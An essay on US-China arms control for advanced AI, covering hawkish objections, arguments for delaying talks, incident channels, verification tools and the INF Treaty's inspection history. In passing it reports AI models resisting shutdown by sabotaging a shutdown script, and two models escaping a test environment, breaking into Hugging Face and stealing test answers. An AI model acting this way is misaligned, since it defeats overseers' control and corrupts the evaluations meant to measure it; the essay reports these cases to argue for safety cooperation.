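Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argued for staying ahead of China in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026) attacked the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Pottinger quoted McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cited an Alibaba scientist who gave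 China at most a 20 per cent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years.

Pottinger wanted China to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still be in second place. He called this a possible "Reagan 'Star Wars' moment", after the missile-defence research that had worried Moscow in the 1980s. Verification-first advocates also cite Reagan, but for signing a treaty rather than for putting the Soviets under pressure. His testimony was about export controls and did not discuss AI agreements, so it shows why a hawk would value the US lead but not how Pottinger would respond to a particular treaty.

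Verification can't settle the objection that an agreement would erase America's lead. If America is eight months ahead and both countries agree to stop at a level that American laboratories have just reached, China can keep to the deal, go on improving at its old pace, and reach that level eight months later. America would then have lost its lead in the most advanced models. Even perfect inspection wouldn't prevent this, because China would be complying.

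America would keep other advantages under a cap on training. Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. America could still run many more copies of the permitted models than China, and could keep its export controls. This might satisfy a hawk who cares about markets and military strength in general, but it won't satisfy one who thinks the next model is the advantage that matters.

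A better reply is that being ahead doesn't protect a country from losing control of its own system. Emily Otto, writing with Lewis and colleagues, argues that self-improving AI would leave either country frantically trying to stop it. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite evidence for this risk. In tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", but still urge America to go as quickly as possible.

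A lead could make America safer if its laboratories used some of the extra months to test their systems and learn to control them, but a country going as fast as possible has decided not to use the time that way. Hawks can fairly answer that the tests pointing to danger were contrived, and that they would rather have an American company face the problem first. That disagreement is about how large the danger is and who can manage it. Data-centre inspections have no bearing on either question, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

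Vice President JD Vance has given a different reason for not slowing down. Asked whether America would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* rightly treats this as a problem of assurance. If Vance meant it literally, proof that China had paused would remove part of his objection.

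Another, more general argument is that rivals who want incompatible things cannot restrain each other. Dodge and Hochberg take it from the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book was titled *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. On this view, states arm because their political aims conflict, so they will undermine any limit that really constrains them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a difficult case for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and neither tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere again. Gray's defenders can fairly reply that the ban constrained little, because both countries kept testing underground. Even so, the treaty suggests that adversaries can agree on a narrow limit while competing over nearly everything else.

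### Washington should bargain later

McGuire is harder for verification-first advocates to dismiss, because he thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement. He accepts that both would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But he argues that Beijing will not bargain in good faith while it still believes it can catch up.

McGuire's evidence is mostly about Chinese behaviour. At the two governments' AI talks in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe Soviet concessions helped cause the Soviet decline. McGuire adds that China's leaders have no memory of an emergency like the Cuban missile crisis that would make them fear catastrophe more than being at a disadvantage.

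McGuire therefore proposes limiting talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through much tighter export controls. He thinks the controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then be frightened enough of American AI to welcome even modest limits on it, and more likely to comply because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish violations. His expectation that a larger lead would improve detection makes his claim that an agreement is "impossible to verify" less absolute than it sounds.

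By September he put the lead at six months to a year. That month he also argued, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, that no trailing state had ever accepted a limit on a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race. Most nuclear treaties preserved rough equality between the superpowers. The 1987 missile treaty favoured America, but Mikhail Gorbachev had already decided that the Soviet Union could not afford to keep competing.

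The record is useful but thin, since it consists of a few treaties between the same two countries. The test ban fits less neatly than the others because the two sides were far from equal in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. McGuire explains that both had already run many tests and collected the data they wanted. If so, a country that is behind can accept a limit when it gives up little by doing so, and a narrow AI agreement is possible before China drops out of the race.

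Inspection doesn't resolve the case for waiting, since McGuire thinks even a well-designed limit would come too early. But waiting for a longer lead takes time. Suppose American progress continues at a steady rate and tighter controls cut Chinese progress to half that pace. The American lead would then grow by half a month every month, taking 20 months to go from eight months to 18, and 32 months to reach 24. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the lead would take ten months to reach 18. Waiting is reasonable if dangerous systems are a decade away, but much less so if they may arrive within two or three years.

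A wider lead might also make Beijing less willing to open its sites. Inspection would show a rival how far behind China was, and the government might see the request as another stage of the pressure campaign. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). McGuire's own evidence suggests a further reason for reluctance. If Chinese strategists believe that Moscow declined partly because it made concessions from weakness, they will be wary of an offer that arrives just when China is weakest.

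Tighter controls could also make inspectors' job harder. They would give Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad and hide both. Inspectors arriving two years later would first have to find equipment that its owners had spent that time concealing. This is a guess about how companies would react, and better tracking of chips might offset the effect.

American incentives would change as well. A government two years ahead has more to lose from a limit than one eight months ahead, and its hawks will make that argument. McGuire intends the lead as a way to get a deal, but once Washington had it, the case for keeping it would be stronger. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein avoid some of this problem by proposing to use the threat of economic pressure to get a mutual slowdown now. Mark Beall, in Townhall, also thought Trump already had enough leverage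 in May.

Some evidence suggests that Beijing is more serious than McGuire believes, though it is mostly travellers' impressions. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people in China raised AI safety unprompted, contrary to what friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect. Three American researchers who visited in April 2026 wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they saw a basis for structured talks on loss of control. But Mallaby was meeting academics and technology companies, and none of these conversations required China to give anything up.

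R Street supports continued talks but opposes signing an agreement. It welcomes crisis channels and discussions of shared concerns, but warns that officials who want something to announce at a summit may end up accepting binding limits. It praises the Cold War hotline as a means of communication in a crisis, not a route to treaties. Yet Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, the same year they signed the nuclear test ban treaty. Advocates of an AI agreement would welcome a similar sequence, with a treaty following a crisis channel, while R Street worries that this could happen.

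American policy in late 2026 combines parts of both approaches. On 16 November Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, AsiaOne reported. A week later, Brookings held an event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, about the formal dialogue and emergency channel for AI incidents that the two governments were moving ahead with. Chinese negotiators should become more willing to discuss limits as the gap widens if McGuire is right, but will keep asking about chips if his critics are.

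## The case for agreeing first on what needs no inspection

Chris McGuire would delay an AI agreement until America has more leverage, and strict believers in "verify, don't trust" would delay it until engineers finish the tools for checking it. Demands for better checking held up some Cold War treaties for years. Harack and colleagues estimate that the wait for AI checking tools could last until about 2030, and AI development would continue in the meantime. In July 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stolen the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them. The US and Chinese governments might reasonably want to discuss such incidents before 2030.

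Some promises don't need inspection. In the inequality given at the start, inspection has to deter a government that would gain *G* by cheating. If breaking a promise would hurt the country that broke it, *G* is negative, and the country has reason to keep the promise even with no chance of getting caught. A government can also do without inspection when a breach would be obvious from outside, or when being deceived would do it little harm. People who want to start small mostly propose promises like these, but a promise nobody wants to break may not change what any government does.

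### Starting with an exchange of methods

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, that the AI dialogue should be a regular meeting of technical experts from both governments rather than a negotiation. The experts would describe how they find and reduce a short list of dangers. The list covers AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and errors such as defective code that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would act in exchange for action by the other. America would adopt a safety test because it was useful, whether or not China adopted it too. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

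This leaves almost nothing to cheat on. If a Chinese expert described a testing method dishonestly, the Americans could try it themselves and find that it didn't work. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude three subjects from the talks: chip export controls, Chinese access to American models, and China's release of its models for anyone to download. On each of these, one government would suspect the other of using safety talks to gain an advantage.

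Their two topics, a shared understanding of risk and the best ways to reduce it, come from *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs in April. A month later, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) tried to set limits on what the two sides share. Singer, who works at Carnegie, would let them discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. He would not let them discuss the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. This limit is sensible but will be awkward in practice, because the most convincing way to explain a red team's method is to show an attack that worked. Partly for this reason,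 Singer wants AI companies to advise the American side.

He thinks the talks have a better chance now than in 2024 because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. This shows that laboratories in the two countries can compare findings without inspecting each other, though not that Beijing would accept a limit.

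MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two governments should not aim for a treaty, "or even shared norms". Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come eventually, but only after the exchanges had restored "a minimum level of trust". Verification-first advocates want the opposite order, with checks taking the place of trust that may never arrive. The Brookings plan therefore also involves a delay, because limits would wait for trust to recover, and nobody has offered even a rough estimate of how long that would take.

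Robert Wright doubts that narrow deals will be enough, whichever order they come in. In NonZero, he accepts that the superpowers managed arms control while bitter rivals, but he expects AI to require much more detailed policy coordination. He thinks this will work only if the US and China also have deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, which would provide what he calls "organic transparency", an informal supplement to official disclosures.

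This argument has some merit. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese distillation comes from papers that Chinese researchers chose to publish, which Reuters reporters could read without any inspection rights. But researchers publish only what they have no reason to hide, and hawks worry most about a secret military project. Washington is also trying to loosen some of the ties that Wright wants to deepen, but his argument doesn't require those ties to come first. He expects the official dialogue to widen as AI advances, provided the two governments can keep it going.

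### What the two governments have promised

At a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. This promise needed no inspection, since each side could see whether the other had turned up.

The meeting still achieved little. As McGuire complained, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House, led the American team. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese agencies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry had only supporting roles. Beijing seems to have seen the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had earlier climate talks, while the Americans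 wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

Later in 2024 the two presidents each declared that people, not AI, must decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. This is the most serious promise in the series, and neither government can check it, because software could take over a step in a launch decision without any sign visible to outsiders. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that both leaders could accept it anyway because neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and the two governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

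In the inequality, *G* is negative for almost any leader, because handing the decision to a program means giving up control over whether the country goes to nuclear war. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that situation. So the temptation to break the promise is real even here.

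After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the American and Chinese governments gave different accounts of what their leaders had agreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry spoke of a dialogue between the two governments. A dialogue wouldn't limit either side, but the protocol, read literally, would limit China a good deal, because almost all Chinese models are open source and anyone, terrorists included, can download them. Compliance would also be easy to check from outside, since an American official could look for the latest Chinese model on the internet. But the AI clauses the two governments published in September don't mention the protocol.

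In September the governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had reported that Bessent would lead it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Economic officials led both sides, which at least avoided the mismatch of Geneva. But the arrangement also put AI safety alongside tariffs, and MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping safety talks well away from disputes over chips.

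A few days later, Xi's state visit to Washington ended with two nearly identical announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House said the countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", would talk again by November, and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs.

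The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that it requires no strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Washington would have its own reason to call Beijing, because it would want Beijing to know that no American official had ordered the attack.

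Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the call. A government that had attacked the bank on purpose could use the same excuse, so Washington might have to hand over records of the agent's actions to show that the attack wasn't deliberate. The channel would therefore still need verification in the emergency where it would be most useful.

Missing alerts are harder still. If a Chinese laboratory nearly lost control of a model and Beijing said nothing, Washington might never find out. A government may also report nothing because it doesn't know about an incident. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in several days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Until then, an American official could not have told Beijing whose models were responsible. Lim and Kok point out that the proposed system gives companies no role. They also recall that American officials could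 not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In mid-November 2026 the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The November dialogue might have settled some of this. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the broadcaster-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that time was very short in September and that both countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The account set out an ambitious agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also wanted consequences for a side that failed to report. Bessent described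 a more modest plan in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

It is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent listed the trip's achievements in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of that interview, mentions no separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month.

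The Shenzhen summit produced a promise about military AI, but the details come from Bessent, who described it in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target halfway through a battle would break the first version but not the second. The second is loose enough that a general who approved the plan the day before could count as involved. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

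The incentives under the Shenzhen pledge differ from those under the nuclear pledge, which it seems to extend. Leaders badly want to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves. But in missile defence or a fight between drone swarms, waiting a few seconds for human approval could mean losing, so *G* may well be positive. The two militaries could accept the Shenzhen pledge because it is vague, but they will have more reason to break it than any other promise so far, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

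Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### Do the small steps limit anything?

None of these steps stops a company from training or releasing a model. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would change little "in terms of actually dialling back competition". Bessent recommended the Shenzhen pledge on the grounds that it had nothing to do with competition. The steps so far were easy because they limit so little.

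MacCarthy and Schonander could answer that an exchange of methods was never meant to limit anything. But they also hope such exchanges will gradually build confidence, and for that purpose it matters a great deal that the promises are easy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. The hawk from earlier puts the chance that China would cheat on a serious limit at 90 per cent. Suppose an honest government always keeps an easy promise, and a government that would cheat on a serious limit keeps an easy one 95 per cent of the time, because it has little reason to break it. After watching China keep ten easy promises, the hawk should still put the chance of cheating at about 84 per cent. Suppose instead that China reports an embarrassing accident in one of its laboratories, and that an honest government would do so 90 per cent of the time but a cheating one only 30 per cent. That single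 report should lower the hawk's estimate from 90 per cent to 75 per cent.

On these assumptions, one alert that disadvantages the government sending it builds more confidence than ten summit statements. This is a good reason to settle the details of the incident channel, especially which accidents a government must report even when it would rather not.

Statements alone also aren't enough for a limit on superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country that races gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if the other races as well. A government that intended to race would therefore want its rival to hold back, and would promise restraint to encourage it. Its promise would sound just like an honest one. The nuclear statement is believable because neither leader gains much by lying, but a leader could gain much more by falsely promising to stop building the most powerful technology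 available.

The talks could still help with the hawks' objection that nobody can define what a treaty would limit. If American and Chinese experts came to agree on which test results show that a model is dangerous, negotiators could write those results into a treaty. Both sides would need competent agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". China's position has also been unclear. A commentary from Tsinghua University complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, leaving Washington to shape much of the discussion.

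Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin piece, thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Outsiders could check compliance with some of these requirements without entering a laboratory. If both countries required developers to ensure their models refuse to help build biological weapons, American testers could download a Chinese model and test whether it refuses. Chinese testers would have more trouble, because Washington has at times restricted foreign access to the strongest American models.

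Rules about release would not cover models that companies keep internal. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so tests of published models would not have found it. A limit that covered such systems would require some view of what happens inside data centres and laboratories, and the two governments would again need to agree on verification.

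### Building the tools while the talks go on

If the limits that matter most need inspection, governments can at least begin preparing for it now. In July 2026, AI company employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked Washington for help with pacing AI. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They particularly fear that AI systems will start designing their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

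The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works at Mark Beall's AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to don't want a pause now but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it. That partly answers the worry about delay, since work on the tools has to start before anyone can use them. But Nolan found the wording "slightly vague", and a request to Washington doesn't commit any company to anything. Some signers, including Amodei, could do more themselves. He doesn't need an international agreement to let engineers try out monitoring equipment in the data centres that Anthropic uses.

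The Institute for Progress would have American officials prepare verification measures through the dialogue with China, which has the advantage of already existing. Bessent's agenda for November did not include verification, and Brookings advises keeping arms control out of the dialogue. The proposal conflicts with that advice less than it seems to, because methods for showing what a data centre has been computing are as technical a subject as methods for red-teaming a model. Experts could compare such verification methods without negotiating any limit. The discussion would cause trouble if one side treated it as a promise to accept inspections.

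American and Chinese authors writing for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, go further and urge the two countries to do some of the research jointly. Officials in each country will be suspicious of a monitoring device designed by a company in the other. They would have more reason to believe its readings if their own engineers had helped to build it and had tried to fool it. Those engineers would also learn its weak points, so the device would have to remain secure even against people who know how it works. Cryptographers meet this standard by publishing their methods and keeping only the keys secret.

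Suppose governments began a serious effort in January 2027, the engineering took five years, and negotiating a treaty took two. They would have a treaty in 2034 if they waited for the tools before negotiating, or in 2032 if they did both at once. Working in parallel saves at most the length of the shorter task, here the negotiation. The saving could be greater if talks persuaded governments to spend more on the engineering, or if a cruder limit needed less of it. But the statement by the laboratory employees, the Institute for Progress recommendation and the proposal for joint research would all shorten the delay without removing it.

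To avoid delaying an agreement, governments would have to let a limit take effect before the tools for checking it were finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, comes closest to proposing this. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a phased start, so the parties would not need the whole system running on the first day. They could begin with a temporary halt to the largest training runs, relying on satellite pictures and declared lists of data centres while engineers developed better checks.

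During that opening phase, each government would trust the other more than a strict verification-first policy allows. A hawk might accept this if the phase was short. Three months of secret training probably wouldn't give China a decisive lead, but two years might. Negotiators could therefore make the early limit expire unless the agreed monitoring was in place by a fixed date. The expiry date would protect Washington from a long period of undetected cheating and give both governments a reason to get the equipment built. However, a government that had lost interest in the deal could easily get out of it by slowing down the engineering until the limit lapsed.

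## How Reagan's missile treaty came to be verified and ratified

The agreement behind Reagan's proverb is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Over the next three years the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from the other side watching. Verification-first advocates consider it the best precedent because a famous hawk made a deal with a government he accused of cheating, and 93 senators approved it. But the United States also demanded almost unlimited inspection, then backed away from that demand when the Soviet Union seemed likely to agree.

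### An offer Moscow was expected to refuse

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Some were Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest were cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Under this "zero option", the Soviet Union would give up missiles it already had in exchange for America not installing new ones.

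Officials have disagreed ever since about whether the Pentagon wanted Moscow to reject the proposal. It was largely the work of Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control. A diplomat quoted in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) remembered that people saw it as "an attempt to sabotage the negotiations". According to the History News Network, Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that it was "not negotiable" and would look like a cover for building more weapons. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials later described it as a cynical way to get the American missiles deployed, while others denied this.

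The historian Ronald Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, thinks that Reagan at least was sincere, because he detested nuclear weapons and had always wanted to abolish them. When Haig conceded at a White House meeting that zero was the ultimate goal, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger answered, "then we should say so." Perle may have liked the offer because he expected Moscow to refuse it, while Reagan may have liked it because he thought Moscow might one day accept. *Reagan's Zero Option*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that the treaty proved the sceptics wrong. They were wrong about what was possible, but a different Soviet leader's acceptance six years later is weak evidence of what Perle expected in 1981.

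For a while the sceptics looked right. The American missiles began arriving in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Reagan refused to improve the offer. "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet," he wrote in his diary.

### "Anytime, anywhere"

The United States had been asking Moscow for on-site inspection for more than 30 years, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. Few agreements had included it before Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In September 1986 the Soviet Union joined the United States and 33 other countries in the Stockholm Document, which let four-person teams observe large military exercises and gave the host country no right to refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987. George Shultz, Haig's successor, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact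 Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) that Gorbachev pounded the table at Reykjavik, a month after Stockholm, and said verification would be essential.

Gorbachev still insisted that any deal on INF missiles also cover long-range weapons and missile defence. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued against this in a memorandum of 25 February 1987, which the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises. His reasons mostly concerned American politics. Iran–Contra had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and Yakovlev argued that Moscow would get no agreement in that time without a major new initiative. The Politburo dropped the condition the next day.

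In March the Americans proposed the strictest inspections they had ever put to Moscow. Each country would station about 200 inspectors at between six and 14 of the other's missile facilities. Each could also visit any suspect site at short notice, and the other could not refuse. People called this idea "anytime, anywhere". An American official admitted, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. He expected both sides to be sensible, though, because the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's.

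In April, Gorbachev offered Shultz deeper inspections than Washington was prepared for, according to the National Security Archive, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban.

In August Washington retreated on inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy wanted to bar surprise inspections wherever Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet inspectors near their own sensitive bases. According to Time, some hard-liners had seen the inspection demand as a way to make Moscow reject the treaty, while the security agencies feared that Moscow would accept. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

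The administration's public explanation was that a worldwide ban needed less inspection. This was reasonable, because if each country may keep 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one has to work out whether it is the hundred-and-first, while under a ban any missile is a violation. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was only their secondary reason. Conservatives were furious, and the Heritage Foundation's arms control expert complained that the new terms would "not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat".

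Three weeks before the signing, the White House tried once more with what officials called the "Froot Loops plan", described in a New York Times article among the press cuttings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Soviet inspectors could visit a Froot Loops cereal factory, but each government would keep a secret list of sites it would never open. American negotiators wondered what would happen if the Soviets put too many places on their list. The chief Soviet negotiator dismissed the plan at once, and the treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at sites that both sides had listed for inspection.

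Soviet negotiators were also less willing than Gorbachev to make concessions. They wanted 10 resident inspectors at each plant, while the Americans wanted 40, and the two sides settled on 30. The Soviets at first refused to provide a photograph of an SS-20 missile, and the photograph arrived only on the morning of the signing.

A week later the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze admitted that the treaty could not rule out hidden Soviet missiles. Only "anytime, anywhere" inspection offered any hope of doing so, he said, and giving Soviet inspectors the same right in America was "not in our own interests". But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without America noticing, so the missiles would have little military value.

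Nitze called this "effective" verification, meaning that America would catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Nixon administration had called much the same standard "adequate", and Reagan's officials had spent years saying that adequate was not good enough. They obtained far stricter inspections than Nixon had, but justified them by much the same standard.

### How the inspections worked

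Each government began by declaring its missiles, its launchers and the places where it kept them. As of November 1987, the Soviet Union listed 1,836 missiles and the United States 859. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that both sides updated these figures every six months and reported each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion.

In July and August 1988, teams of ten inspectors checked the declarations. The Americans could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Both countries then took their missiles to a few elimination sites and crushed, burned, exploded or cut them up in front of the other side's inspectors. Each could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Inspectors made further visits and confirmed that the old bases were empty.

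Each side could return to the other's listed sites at short notice 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and ten times a year for the last five, a total of 185 visits each over 13 years. An inspection team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop banned equipment from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors could look into any space large enough to hold a banned item. Their reports recorded only facts, and their governments decided whether those facts amounted to a violation.

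Votkinsk, a factory town near the Urals, posed a special problem because workers there had assembled the SS-20 and were still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The first stages of the two looked very similar. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived at Votkinsk and watched the factory gates day and night. They could measure and weigh whatever left, and could look inside missile canisters eight times a year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The Soviets also agreed to open the sheds at SS-25 bases on request so that American satellites could photograph the inside.

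Instruments at the gates raised another difficulty. The Soviets needed to read everything an American device sent home, to be sure it was not being used to spy, while the Americans needed to know that nobody had altered the readings. An article in the CIA file describes a solution from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories. A computer would divide the readings into blocks and scramble the first with a secret key. It would combine the result with the second block, scramble that, and repeat this through the last block. The device would attach the final result to the readable data as a seal. Anyone who changed a reading would also have to change the seal, which was impossible without the key. The Americans would later hand over old keys so that the Soviets could check that the seals contained no hidden messages.

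Much of the verification system was unfinished when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Officials were still choosing the sensors for Votkinsk in January 1988. The Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency had about 40 officers in February and was inspecting Soviet bases by July. The two governments agreed on further verification rules in December 1989. This precedent supports building verification tools during talks more than delaying talks until the tools exist. However, inspectors in 1988 did much of their work with tape measures, scales and cameras, and AI inspectors would need equipment that is harder to make.

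The treaty allowed the two countries more than 340 inspections in the first year, by Harahan's count. They carried out more than 230, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. By the end of May 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

In the summer of 1988 the superpowers also tested equipment for verifying a different agreement. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable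 as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The governments compared these results with readings from earthquake sensors, agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and then ratified the treaty. Neither country had to accept a new limit to take part, so the experiment is a precedent for the joint research on AI verification that American and Chinese researchers have proposed.

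### Ninety-three votes to five

Reagan's proverb did not satisfy everyone on the right. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus called him a "useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", as the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reported. An advertisement in the Washington Times, reproduced in Unredacted's *The Conservative Caucus in 1988* (2010), compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who appeased Hitler. National Review, a magazine that had long supported Reagan, ran the cover line "Reagan's Suicide Pact".

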